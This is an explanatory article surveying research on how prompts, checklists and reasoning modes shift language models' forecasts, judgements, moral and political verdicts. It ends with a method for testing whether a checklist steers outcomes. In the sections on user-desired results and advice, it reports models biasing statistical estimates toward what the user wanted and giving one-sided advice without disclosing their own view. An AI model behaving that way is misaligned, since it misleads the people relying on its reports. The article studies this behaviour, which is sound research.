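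In the first study, the instructions hardly changed the models' average forecast of a "yes", which was 45.3% with the control prompt and between 42.7% and 47.9% with the others. The forecasts' average distance from 50% changed much more, from 13.4 points with the control prompt to 19.9 with the Bayesian one, so the Bayesian prompt made the forecasts more extreme without making them more one-sided.

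More extreme forecasts can be better or worse. With f for the forecast and o for the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score can be rewritten as:

(f − o)² = 0.25 + (f − 0.5)² − 2(f − 0.5)(o − 0.5)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from 50%, whatever the outcome. The third is a reward for moving in the right direction, which becomes a further penalty if the direction is wrong. The average penalty under each prompt can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations, and the change in reward can then be calculated from the penalty and the score.

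| Instruction | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% (points) | Change in penalty | Change in reward | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 45.3% | 13.4 | | | |
| Work step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 | +0.017 | +0.033 | −0.016 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.027 | +0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |

The penalty and reward columns are newly calculated and only approximate, because the models refused some questions. The last column gives simple averages, which differ slightly from the main analysis.

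Working step by step and choosing among five candidates made the models about equally bold, but with opposite results. The step-by-step forecasts moved mostly in the right direction, though this gain wasn't significant in the main analysis. With five candidates, the models got worse at picking the right direction. The Bayesian forecasts spread out without becoming any better informed.

Bayes' rule treats both hypotheses alike, so the fault must lie in how the models applied it. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. Double counting may also have contributed, since the prompt asked for an update after every piece of information, even if several overlapped.

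Another prompt warned the models to "be cautious of overconfidence". With the warning, their forecasts were on average 13.7 points from 50%, practically the same as without it, and no more accurate. Friedman's officials became more cautious after reading a similar warning, so developers can't assume that advice that works on people will work on a model.

The steady averages in the first study don't rule out steering, because a prompt could push forecasts towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. The averages differed more in the second study, where the mean forecast was 38.4% when the prompt combined two instructions about similar past cases, and 50% with the superforecasters' five steps. Past cases often favour "no", since many of the questions were about unusual events such as a large company's bankruptcy. The combined prompt's lean towards "no" looks more like a correction than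 steering, because its forecasts were about as accurate as the control's, while those from the five steps were less accurate.

### Prompts matter less to newer models

These models are old, and AI forecasting has improved a lot since. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI models have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

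Vivalt asked newer models to predict the results of economics studies, mostly randomised trials, from the researchers' published plans. On 21 papers released since May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, while simply predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Prompting instead for a structured comparison with earlier research, or for a mixture of scenarios, changed the results very little.

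The models also gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results, so those models had little need for a warning about overconfidence.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found similarly small effects of wording on the American law school entrance test. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions using three prompts. One simply asked the question, and another allowed only the letter of the answer. The third told the model to identify the premises and conclusion, eliminate each wrong answer with reasons and confirm its choice. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the plain question and 98.6% with each of the other two prompts. Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0% with all three.

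Turning off the private thinking that these models do before answering had a larger effect, lowering GPT-5 to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 to 95.4%. Reasoning therefore helped, but the models already did it without instructions. A model that scores 98.8% has almost no room to improve, so the test can't show whether a prescribed method would help with harder problems, though it is better evidence that the method did little harm.

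The study also shows that a small test of prompts can be misleading. On a set of 77 questions, one small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, but on the 1,037 questions its scores were all between 61% and 64%.

Models without such training respond less predictably to an instruction to reason. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), asking Llama 3.1 to reason before answering lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4% on one set of questions and raised it from 12.8% to 36.3% on another.

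### Asking the same question the other way round

Wording still matters when developers use models to judge whether a text is toxic or an answer is true. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a response was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair.

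None of the models was fully consistent, although the prompts asked them to reason step by step. GPT-5-mini did best, contradicting itself on 5.7% of pairs on average across four tasks, while the smallest Llama model did so on 66%. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of the toxicity pairs but on 10.7% of the pairs about whether a response gave usable help with a forbidden goal. Like Friedman's paired questions, this test finds errors even when the right answers aren't known.

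Some of the contradictions reflected a lean towards one answer. All four Llama models leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI models towards "no", while the Qwen models differed among themselves. The leans were under 4 percentage points, except in one small Qwen model that leaned 18 points towards "no".

Even a slight bias toward one answer can work for or against the same text, depending on how the question is worded. A judge that says "no" too often will let through some toxic text when asked "Is this toxic?" and flag some harmless text when asked "Is this non-toxic?" Someone writing a checklist chooses between such wordings for every item, for example by asking whether a claim goes beyond the evidence or whether the evidence supports it.

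### When the user wants a particular result

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether models change an analysis to suit the person who asked for it. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. The mergers gradually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three, so the average rise by the end was 4.2%. A sound analysis that averages over the whole period gives about 2%, because prices rose little or not at all in the early months.

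Fourteen models analysed these data 15 or 30 times with each of three prompts. In the neutral prompt, the user asked them to "determine the effect" of the mergers. In another, the user wanted to show that hospitals raised prices, and in the last, that they didn't.

The better models' estimates generally rose when the user wanted an increase and fell towards zero when the user wanted none. The fall was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Models that were more accurate with the neutral prompt tended to shift their estimates further towards the result the user wanted. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model with a larger set of defensible analyses to choose from has more ways to reach that result.

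Their measure may exaggerate this trade-off because it compares the fall in a model's estimate with the estimate it gave under the neutral prompt. A model that is bad at statistics may find no effect under the neutral prompt, which leaves its estimate no room to fall and can make the model look steadfast.

One could also argue that a user who writes "I want to show" has asked for advocacy, and that the models supplied it. Allen and Peterson reply that a model can present a result charitably without changing the estimate. They are right whenever the user, or a reader of the user's report, will take the estimate as a finding.

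In this experiment the models leaned towards whatever the user wanted, so the bias could go in either direction. A scaffold can bias a model in the same direction every time. If a developer's instructions always begin with "find the flaws in this study", the model gets the same hint about the desired result regardless of what is in the study.

### Warning models about misleading hints

Instructions can also correct an error. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes an experiment in which Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues gave ten models 400 exam-style radiology questions with four options each. Some prompts contained a misleading hint, such as a confident statement written as if by an expert.

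That kind of hint reduced average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on questions without images, and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with images. Guessing would achieve 25%, so on the questions with images the models must often have followed the hint to a wrong answer.

The researchers then told the models to look for cues that might mislead them and disregard those cues before answering. This audit raised accuracy by 5.6 points on the text questions and 15.8 points on the image questions. If those gains are averages over the three kinds of hint, the audit recovered about half of the loss on text and a little over a third on images. Showing the models an example of a misled answer raised accuracy slightly less on text, by 4.0 points, and more on images, by 24.9 points.

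The audit pushes models away from hints, which was correct in this test because the hints were misleading. But a radiologist's confident statement is often correct, and a model that ignored it would lose useful information. A balanced test would also include correct hints.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, found that the effect of such warnings depends on the task. The researchers misled 17 models with text that only looked like reasoning, for example by putting "let me think" before a wrong answer. Warnings and requests to reflect raised accuracy by up to 10% on factual questions. On questions about which answer people preferred, these prompts had little effect, and asking reasoning models to reflect on their judgement sometimes lowered their accuracy by 8%.

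### "Check your answer"

An instruction to check an answer sounds neutral because the model is free to keep it. But checking can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones, and its effect depends on how many of each there are. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that checking fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by:

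(1 − a)r − as

Checking therefore helps only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is right half the time needs to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If it is right 90% of the time, it needs to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, five models without built-in thinking reviewed their own answers. They changed 342 correct answers to wrong ones and fixed 233 wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 2.1%. In about 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had found a problem that wasn't there. The reviews did less damage on harder questions, as the formula predicts.

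Checking can also change which kind of answer a model prefers. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on logic puzzles in which the premises proved a conclusion, disproved it or, in half of the puzzles, left it unknown. The models answered each puzzle and then had to review and refine their answer.

| Model | Correct on true-or-false puzzles, before and after review | Correct on "unknown" puzzles, before and after review |
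|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% → 30% | 27% → 51% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21% → 32% | 76% → 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% → 58% | 86% → 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% → 55% | 52% → 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% → 40% | 67% → 42% |

Each model improved on the kind of puzzle it had been worse at and got worse at the other kind. Overall accuracy fell for all five, by 0.5 to 13 points. The models may have treated the request for a review as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Testing only GPT-4o would suggest that checking makes models more cautious, while testing only Llama would suggest the opposite. All five models are now old, so newer ones may react differently.

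Other research is more favourable to checking. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), having models criticise and rewrite their own answers raised average accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on school mathematics, from 75.1% to 81.8% on harder mathematics, and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But GPQA's questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and part of the gain from 18.6% may come from repairing answers in the wrong format.

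Research from 2023 found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether self-correction helps depends on the task, since models can assess whether an answer meets explicit constraints. For example, it is easier to check that a timetable has no clashes than that an argument about diet is sound.

### What to do when unsure

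Some prompts include a default. One of Schoenegger and colleagues' 38 prompts told the models to give no forecast "if you think you cannot forecast this question for any reason". The models declined about 40% of the time, and the forecasts they did give were no more accurate than the control prompt's forecasts for the same questions. This comparison doesn't show whether they declined the questions they would have got wrong. A manager who carries on as before whenever there is no forecast would do so much more often because of that one sentence in the prompt.

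A default matters just as much when a model decides whether to accept something. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that writes machine-learning papers and has a language model review them. The review prompt in a later account, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), includes a leading conference's reviewer guidelines and examples of human reviews. The prompt also mentions that the paper was submitted to a "prestigious ML venue", which might encourage strictness.

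In the 2024 test on 500 conference submissions, the automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, about the same as human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. A reviewer that would accept 80% of the accepted papers and 50% of the rejected ones scores 0.65, as does one that would accept 50% and 20%, respectively.

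These two reviewers also discriminate equally well (d′ = 0.84), but their thresholds are on opposite sides of neutral, with the first lenient (c = −0.42) and the second strict (c = +0.42). A developer could turn the lenient reviewer into the strict one by telling it to reject any paper it was unsure about. It would then reject many more papers, but its balanced accuracy would not change.

### Written steps and the verdict

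The steps a model writes out when it follows a scaffold may not be the reasons for its verdict, though readers naturally take them that way. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the answers a model gave to forecasting questions when made to respond immediately with those it usually gave after writing out its reasoning. The two matched on 67% of the questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led back to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

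Mostly, the reasoning made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured. That fits the bolder forecasts Schoenegger and colleagues got by asking for step-by-step reasoning. But reasoning changes the answer more on some tasks than on others. Turning on thinking corrected 38 of GPT-5's wrong answers to Ku's law school questions and made only 3 of its right answers wrong.

Hwang and colleagues' experiment shows how unreliable such a record can be. The judges often gave contradictory verdicts on the same text and then gave flawed reasoning to justify the contradiction. Someone who saw only one answer would have found reasons for its verdict, but no sign that the opposite wording would have produced the opposite verdict.

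## Reasoning instructions for language models on contested questions

Researchers can test whether an instruction changes a model's verdicts and which side gains, even when people disagree about the right answer and the verdicts can't be marked right or wrong. The simplest such experiment lets a model generate reasoning before it answers a moral question.

### Thinking before a moral verdict

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, ranging from runaway trolleys to predictive policing. Each model judged every scenario three times with its built-in reasoning off (or as low as it would go) and three times with it on, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, or deontology, which judges them by duties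 and rules.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Named frameworks that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9% | 15% |

With thinking on, the models didn't move towards a common framework. DeepSeek named utilitarianism in 48% of its answers, compared with 43% with thinking off. GPT-5.5 named both main frameworks more often, and the other three models hardly changed. None of these shifts was statistically significant. Madur doesn't report which way the verdicts moved, but even if all of Qwen's changes went from "permissible" to "wrong", the net shift would be only 9 points.

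Without thinking, the models were unanimous on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed, and this increased to 6.7 with thinking. The increase is significant by itself (p = .026), but Madur warns that it is one of about 20 comparisons and wouldn't be significant after correcting for that number. On a second measure of agreement, the confidence interval for the increase includes zero.

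Another reason for caution is that Madur picked the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed on them without thinking. A model sometimes changes its verdict when it answers again, so some of the disagreement would probably have disappeared on any second test. The other 79 scenarios had been unanimous, so they could only lose agreement, and four of them did. Over all the scenarios, the share of agreeing pairs rose only from about 90% to 91%.

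The average amount of thinking ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. In both modes the prompt required a verdict, a confidence level, a framework and reasons, so even the "instant" answers followed a short template.

Other research gives little sign that reasoning pushes models in one moral direction. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated their test with reworded prompts. With these prompts, GPT-4o chose the utilitarian answer at least 99% of the time on the trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one person and saves five, and so did the reasoning models. Results on a harder dilemma were mixed.

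*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that Qwen models scored 0.33 points further left with thinking than without it on the economic scale of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire whose scales run from −10 to 10. This hints at a political direction, but the shift is small, and the study attributes it to the whole set-up, not to the reasoning alone.

### Telling a model which evidence to look for

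Unlike thinking mode, which makes a model reason but leaves the steps open, a checklist prescribes the steps. No published study appears to have applied a full critical-thinking checklist to contested questions and measured which side gained overall. Whether such checklists push models towards one side is therefore untested on the questions where people are most likely to worry about it.

The instruction, the material supplied with the question, and the model's existing leaning can each slant the verdict. Researchers have tested parts of this process, with different experiments varying each of the three.

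*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 160 prompts about ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, running each prompt ten times on each model. Every prompt stated a belief of the user's, such as that abortion is totally justified, and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half the prompts also told the model to focus either on evidence that supported the user's view or on evidence that challenged it.

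A model that ignored this instruction would give the same answer either way, so it would comply half the time by chance. The models complied 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the topic. On whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the rate was 75%, meaning models agreed with the user about 50 points more often when the prompt asked for supporting evidence. Without the instruction, the user's belief had much less effect, and models gave the matching answer 43% to 57% of the time. In the three models with adjustable reasoning, raising it from medium to high made no difference.

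"Look for evidence against the claim" is a standard item on critical-thinking checklists, and here a similar instruction changed many answers from yes to no. The instruction treats both sides alike in that it works against whichever claim the user states, but a model asked to challenge "abortion is justified" will tend to reach a different verdict from one asked to challenge "abortion is unjustified".

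The experiment probably exaggerates the effect a good checklist would have. A model told to focus on one side's evidence and then answer yes or no could reasonably treat this as a request to argue that side, whereas many checklists cover the evidence on both sides.

A step can also favour one type of reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), three models worked through moral problems in set steps. At the step for considering several perspectives, all three converged on utilitarian reasoning, whatever they favoured at other steps, though it made up less than a third of their reasoning at that step. An instruction to "weigh the effects on everyone involved" suits people who judge acts by their consequences better than people who think some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, even though it sounds impartial.

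*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) held the moral conflict constant and varied how the story was written and how four models had to respond. Changing the required form of the answer reversed more verdicts than any other change.

### Supplying the arguments

Many procedures have the model read arguments before it judges. *MillStone* took 107 issues from ProCon, a debate website, and asked for the model's position with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for both. Five models answered questions on all the issues, and another four on the ten most disputed. The models answered 90 times for each set of arguments, across six neutral wordings of the question.

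Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about taking down historic statues depended heavily on the arguments it was given. With none, the model split evenly. With only supporting arguments it favoured removal every time, and with only opposing ones it was against removal 97% of the time. Three arguments for removal and one against raised support from 50% to 93%, while one for and three against lowered it only to about 41%. This is a failure of symmetry but not proof of bias, because ProCon's arguments for removal may have been better.

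When the prompt contained no arguments about gun control, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side 83% of the time. Adding arguments, even equal numbers for each side, almost eliminated refusals. Setting out both sides in a prompt may therefore lead a model to take a side when it would otherwise have refused.

*MillStone* is less clear on whether a single dissenting argument has more effect when it supports a claim or when it opposes one. Its results section reports that opposing arguments had more effect on nearly all the models, but its conclusion reports the reverse for the Claude and Llama models.

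In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, mostly in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They asked each question directly and then in four other ways, and counted how often the model's answer changed sides. They used translated prompts with only seven of the models and 18 of the issues.

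| Change to the prompt | Stance changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A brief argument for the other side | 45 of 216 | 21% |
| Brief arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17% |
| The question reversed | 27 of 216 | 13% |
| A local language | 30 of 126 | 24% |

Giving a model both sides' arguments changed its verdict almost as often as giving it only the opposing side's. The arguments were very short. On Crimea, for example, the prompt said that Russia "argues self-determination" and Ukraine "cites sovereignty". Some of the changes are probably noise, because every model also switched sides at least once when asked a paraphrase of a direct question. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's stance never changed.

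The effect of language suggests that training data can act like supplied material. GPT-4o-mini's answers supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when the questions were in Greek and Turkey's when they were in Turkish. But DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, and none of the prompt changes made a difference on four of them. Alali and colleagues count changes but don't total them by direction, so their figures don't show whether any method favoured one side overall.

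Whoever chooses what a model reads has some control over its answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers to political questions after reading long texts from the opposing side, but only 11% after doing its own research online. A model that does its own research may find both sides, or it may pick sources that fit the answer it already had. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) also found that four smaller models usually moved towards whatever argument the prompt contained.

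### The side a model already favours

Most models start on the liberal side of the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight in role-played scenarios, on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok scored about −8, a difference from zero that could be due to chance.

Such scores depend partly on the test. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that forced-choice questionnaires don't allow a balanced answer, so the format may create some of the lean. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models' answers moved 28 to 62 percentage points to the right when the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican. The study argues that the usual test prompt isn't neutral, because models respond to who they infer is asking.

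This effect is much larger than the one Adas and colleagues found for a stated belief. A user's political identity may reveal more about the answers they would like than a single opinion does. Their prompts also required a yes or no answer to sweeping claims, which left little room for tact.

A model's initial position also affects how it responds to arguments. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then showed them arguments for positions on the other side. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a position up to two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. A checklist that asks for the most extreme opposing view may therefore move a model no further than one that asks for a moderate objection.

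### Advice that leans towards the model's own answer

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured how a leaning affects advice. They asked six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose a side and treated that choice as the model's own position. Then, in separate conversations, they had a user lean towards each side in turn and write "Help me think this through."

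Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and positive scores meant support for the side the model had chosen. If s₁ is the score when the user shares the model's position and s₂ the score when the user opposes it, then:

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

user influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A model that always fully supports its own side has an own influence of 4 and a user influence of 0. One that always fully supports the user has the reverse. On the policy questions, the averages were:

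| Model | Own influence | User influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Three of the models mostly backed whatever the user thought, two mostly declined to give a verdict, and Grok often argued for its own side. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength when told to, which is what AI companies' tests of even-handedness usually check. The models pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy questions.

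Across all topics, replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% of the time when it had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't mention having a view of its own.

Some of these replies look like critical thinking. Claude Sonnet 5 offered to "pressure-test" the view of a user who wanted to keep a small team's code in several repositories, and made the same offer to a user who wanted a single one. Both replies favoured a single repository, the side the model had chosen, with scores of +2.5 and +2.0, so it did not test the two views equally.

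A checklist could fail in the same way. On these figures, a model told to reject every view that drew one-sided criticism would reject views it opposed nearly three times as often as views it shared. Nobody could see this slant by reading the checklist, because it would come from how the model applied the instructions.

Unequal criticism can also be fair. One of the questions was whether to stand in the aisle while a plane is taxiing, and any sensible adviser would criticise standing more than staying seated. But the models didn't all favour the same sides, so they can't all have favoured the side with the better argument.

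Pradhan and colleagues found more direct evidence that the leaning affects the advice. In three models, they identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreement with the user from disagreement, and pushed it the opposite way while the model wrote its reply. This reversed the advice in two of the models. Qwen's average score, for example, went from +1.29 to −1.76. The study's main weaknesses are that it used one wording for each kind of request and relied on other models to judge the replies.

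### Grok's rule about the media

Elon Musk's company xAI publishes the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, so outsiders can examine a sceptical rule that was applied to millions of people's questions. In May 2025, according to *xAI Publishes Grok System Prompts*, the instructions described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Fortune (2025) reported that in early July xAI added a line telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

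The rule is partly justified, because opinion columns are usually slanted and the same instruction told Grok to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy. But it singles out one kind of source, when a politician's speech, a company's press release or a post on X, Musk's social network, can be just as slanted. The rule also has Grok presume bias instead of checking for it, so Grok discounts an accurate column as much as a misleading one.

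Suppose that opinion in the press favours one side of a dispute by 3 to 1, posts on X favour the other side by 3 to 1, and both deserve equal trust. Together they leave the odds even. If Grok gives the press half its proper weight, by taking the square root of its ratio, the odds become 1.73 to 3, and the probability that the side favoured by the press is right falls from 50% to 37%. A rule that discounts the press therefore helps whichever side has less support there, and that side varies by topic.

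xAI soon made the rule more even. The version in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025) presumes bias in viewpoints from "media and X users". In the example, this discounts both sources equally and makes the odds even again, though the rule still leaves out politicians and companies.

xAI doesn't appear to have given a reason for the line about the media. The closest thing to a reason is the instruction in the May prompt to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality". If Grok had been relying too heavily on the press, an instruction to rely on it less could have been a fair correction, but xAI would have needed to measure that error first. The company's statement of 15 July, quoted in Willison (2025), is about other problems. Grok gave its surname as "MechaHitler", an answer taken from a viral meme, and searched for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. The Decoder, a technology news site,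 reported such searches on abortion and free speech, even though the instructions called for sources from all parties.

Grok's answers moved to the right in July. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* analysis, Grok answered on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, after xAI had instructed it not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, Grok answered that this idea was "subjective fluff" and that there were only two.

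Rules about the media plausibly contributed, but xAI changed several lines at once, including one that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* adds that Musk had just announced an improved Grok, and that the company could have made other changes privately. Willison noticed that one instruction xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had never appeared in the published history. To isolate the effect of the media rule, someone would have to ask the same version of Grok the same questions with and without that line.

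## How to test whether a procedure steers

Testing Grok with and without its line about the media would show only whether the line changes the answers. The tester would need a separate comparison to learn each of three other things: whether any other line of that length would have changed them too, whether the line treats both sides of a dispute alike, and whether the new answers are better. The same comparisons work for a checklist that a person or team uses.

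### Six steps

Suppose a newspaper is thinking of using a ten-item checklist to judge claims about gun control, and an editor wants to know whether it favours one side. The editor could take these steps:

| Step | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the checklist, the questions and the scoring before seeing any results | That nobody chose the rules to suit the outcome | A slant in the questions themselves |
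| Compare the checklist with no checklist and with a placebo of equal length | Whether the checklist's advice changes verdicts | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Run a swap test on mirrored questions | Whether the two sides get different treatment | A standard that is the same for both sides but harder for one to meet |
| Run a known-answer test balanced between the sides | Whether the changes fix errors or create them | What happens when nobody agrees on the answer |
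| Remove one item at a time | Which item causes a shift | Items that do the same job as each other |
| Repeat with other wordings and other models or people | Whether the result was a fluke of one set-up | Faults that all the set-ups share |

A placebo here is a text with the same length and layout as the checklist but no advice about evidence, such as ten reminders to read the question carefully and write in full sentences. If the placebo shifts the verdicts as much as the checklist does, the advice about evidence probably isn't responsible. Some studies of the game Bad News used Tetris as a similar control. A placebo can also bias the verdicts, so it is worth trying two or three.

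A model starts afresh in each conversation, so the editor can give it every question under every condition. People remember their earlier answers, so with a team the editor should divide the questions into two sets. Half the team should use the checklist on the first set only, and the other half on the second set only. The editor can then compare the verdicts on each set with and without the checklist.

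The swap test needs two kinds of reversal. The editor can keep the evidence the same and reverse the question, from "Do background checks reduce shootings?" to "Do background checks fail to reduce shootings?" The editor can also keep the question the same, reverse the result of an invented study, and see whether both versions get the same marks for quality. Lord and colleagues had people imagine a study with the opposite result, but the editor can write one. A checklist can pass both tests and still favour one type of claim, as ACH's scoring rule favours vague hypotheses.

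For the known-answer test, the editor needs four equally sized groups of claims: true and false ones that help supporters of gun control, and true and false ones that help opponents. With fewer groups, a checklist that makes people reject more claims of every kind could look like one that favours a side. The claims also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement.

Testing a ten-item checklist by removing one item at a time takes ten comparisons. Even if no item has any effect, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one comparison will look significant at the 5% level, so the editor should retest any suspicious item on new questions. The method can also miss items that do have an effect. If one item is about whether the sample was large enough and another is about whether the estimate is precise, removing either may change nothing because the other still has the same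 effect. Testing each item alone helps to find such pairs.

Repeating the test matters because models can respond to the same instruction in opposite ways, as they did when Ling and colleagues told them to review their answers. But asking each of 200 questions in five wordings gives 1,000 answers to still only 200 questions, so treating every answer as a separate piece of evidence would make a weak result look strong.

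### Forty changed verdicts

Suppose a model judges 200 contested claims, first with a placebo and then with the checklist. The checklist changes 40 verdicts, 29 from helping opponents of gun control to helping supporters, and 11 from helping supporters to helping opponents.

If each change were equally likely to go either way, the 40 changes would be like 40 tosses of a fair coin. An exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

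p = 2 × [C(40, 29) + C(40, 30) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.006

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k changes out of 40. The result is strong evidence that verdicts move towards A when this model uses this checklist on questions like these. The net shift is 18 verdicts out of 200, or 9 percentage points.

The p-value contains no information about whether the shift is fair. It would be the same if all 40 new verdicts were right or if all 40 were wrong. The editor therefore runs the same model on 200 claims with known answers, where A is right on 100 and B on 100. Suppose that 29 verdicts again move to A and 11 to B. Those totals are compatible with very different effects:

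| What the checklist did | Correct where A is right | Correct where B is right | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected a lean towards B | 65 → 87 | 85 → 89 | 50 → 24 |
| Steered towards A | 75 → 84 | 75 → 66 | 50 → 50 |
| Added random error | 50 → 50 | 95 → 77 | 55 → 73 |

When the checklist corrects a lean, the model at first misses far more of the answers that favour A than of those that favour B. Of the 40 changes, 33 fix an error, and the remaining errors fall about equally on the two sides. When the checklist steers, the model starts out balanced, and the checklist fixes 20 errors and creates 20 new ones. The total stays the same, but the model now wrongly rejects B 34 times and A only 16 times. It is hardly better at telling the two kinds of case apart (d′ goes from 1.35 to 1.41).

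Random error can look like a preference for A when a model starts with more B verdicts than A verdicts. Before using the checklist, the model in the last row answered B on 145 claims and A on 55. A checklist that reversed one verdict in five at random would, on average, move 29 of the 145 to A and 11 of the 55 to B. Both rates are 20%, so comparing rates instead of counts shows that the checklist doesn't favour A. On questions where the model mostly answered A, the same checklist would move more verdicts to B than to A.

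The sign test also assumes that the changes are independent. If 15 of the 29 moves towards A came from claims about a single law, the other changes would split 14 to 11, which could easily be chance (p = .69). The editor should check for this before reporting a slant. The editor should be just as careful about reporting no slant, because even if 60% of all changes really went to A, a test with 40 changes would reach significance only about one time in five.

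### When the answer is unknown

A checklist that does well on questions with known answers can still steer on contested ones, because different items may decide the verdicts. For example, one item might be "if the evidence is mixed, keep the present policy". This default might decide only 4 of 200 verdicts on claims with known answers, where the evidence is seldom mixed, but 100 of 200 on contested claims. A model may also reproduce answers to well-known questions from its training, regardless of the checklist.

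The editor can narrow this gap by using questions that people once disputed but have since settled, such as whether others could reproduce a study's result. The editor should give the model only evidence from before the answer was known, and choose a model whose training data also ends before then.

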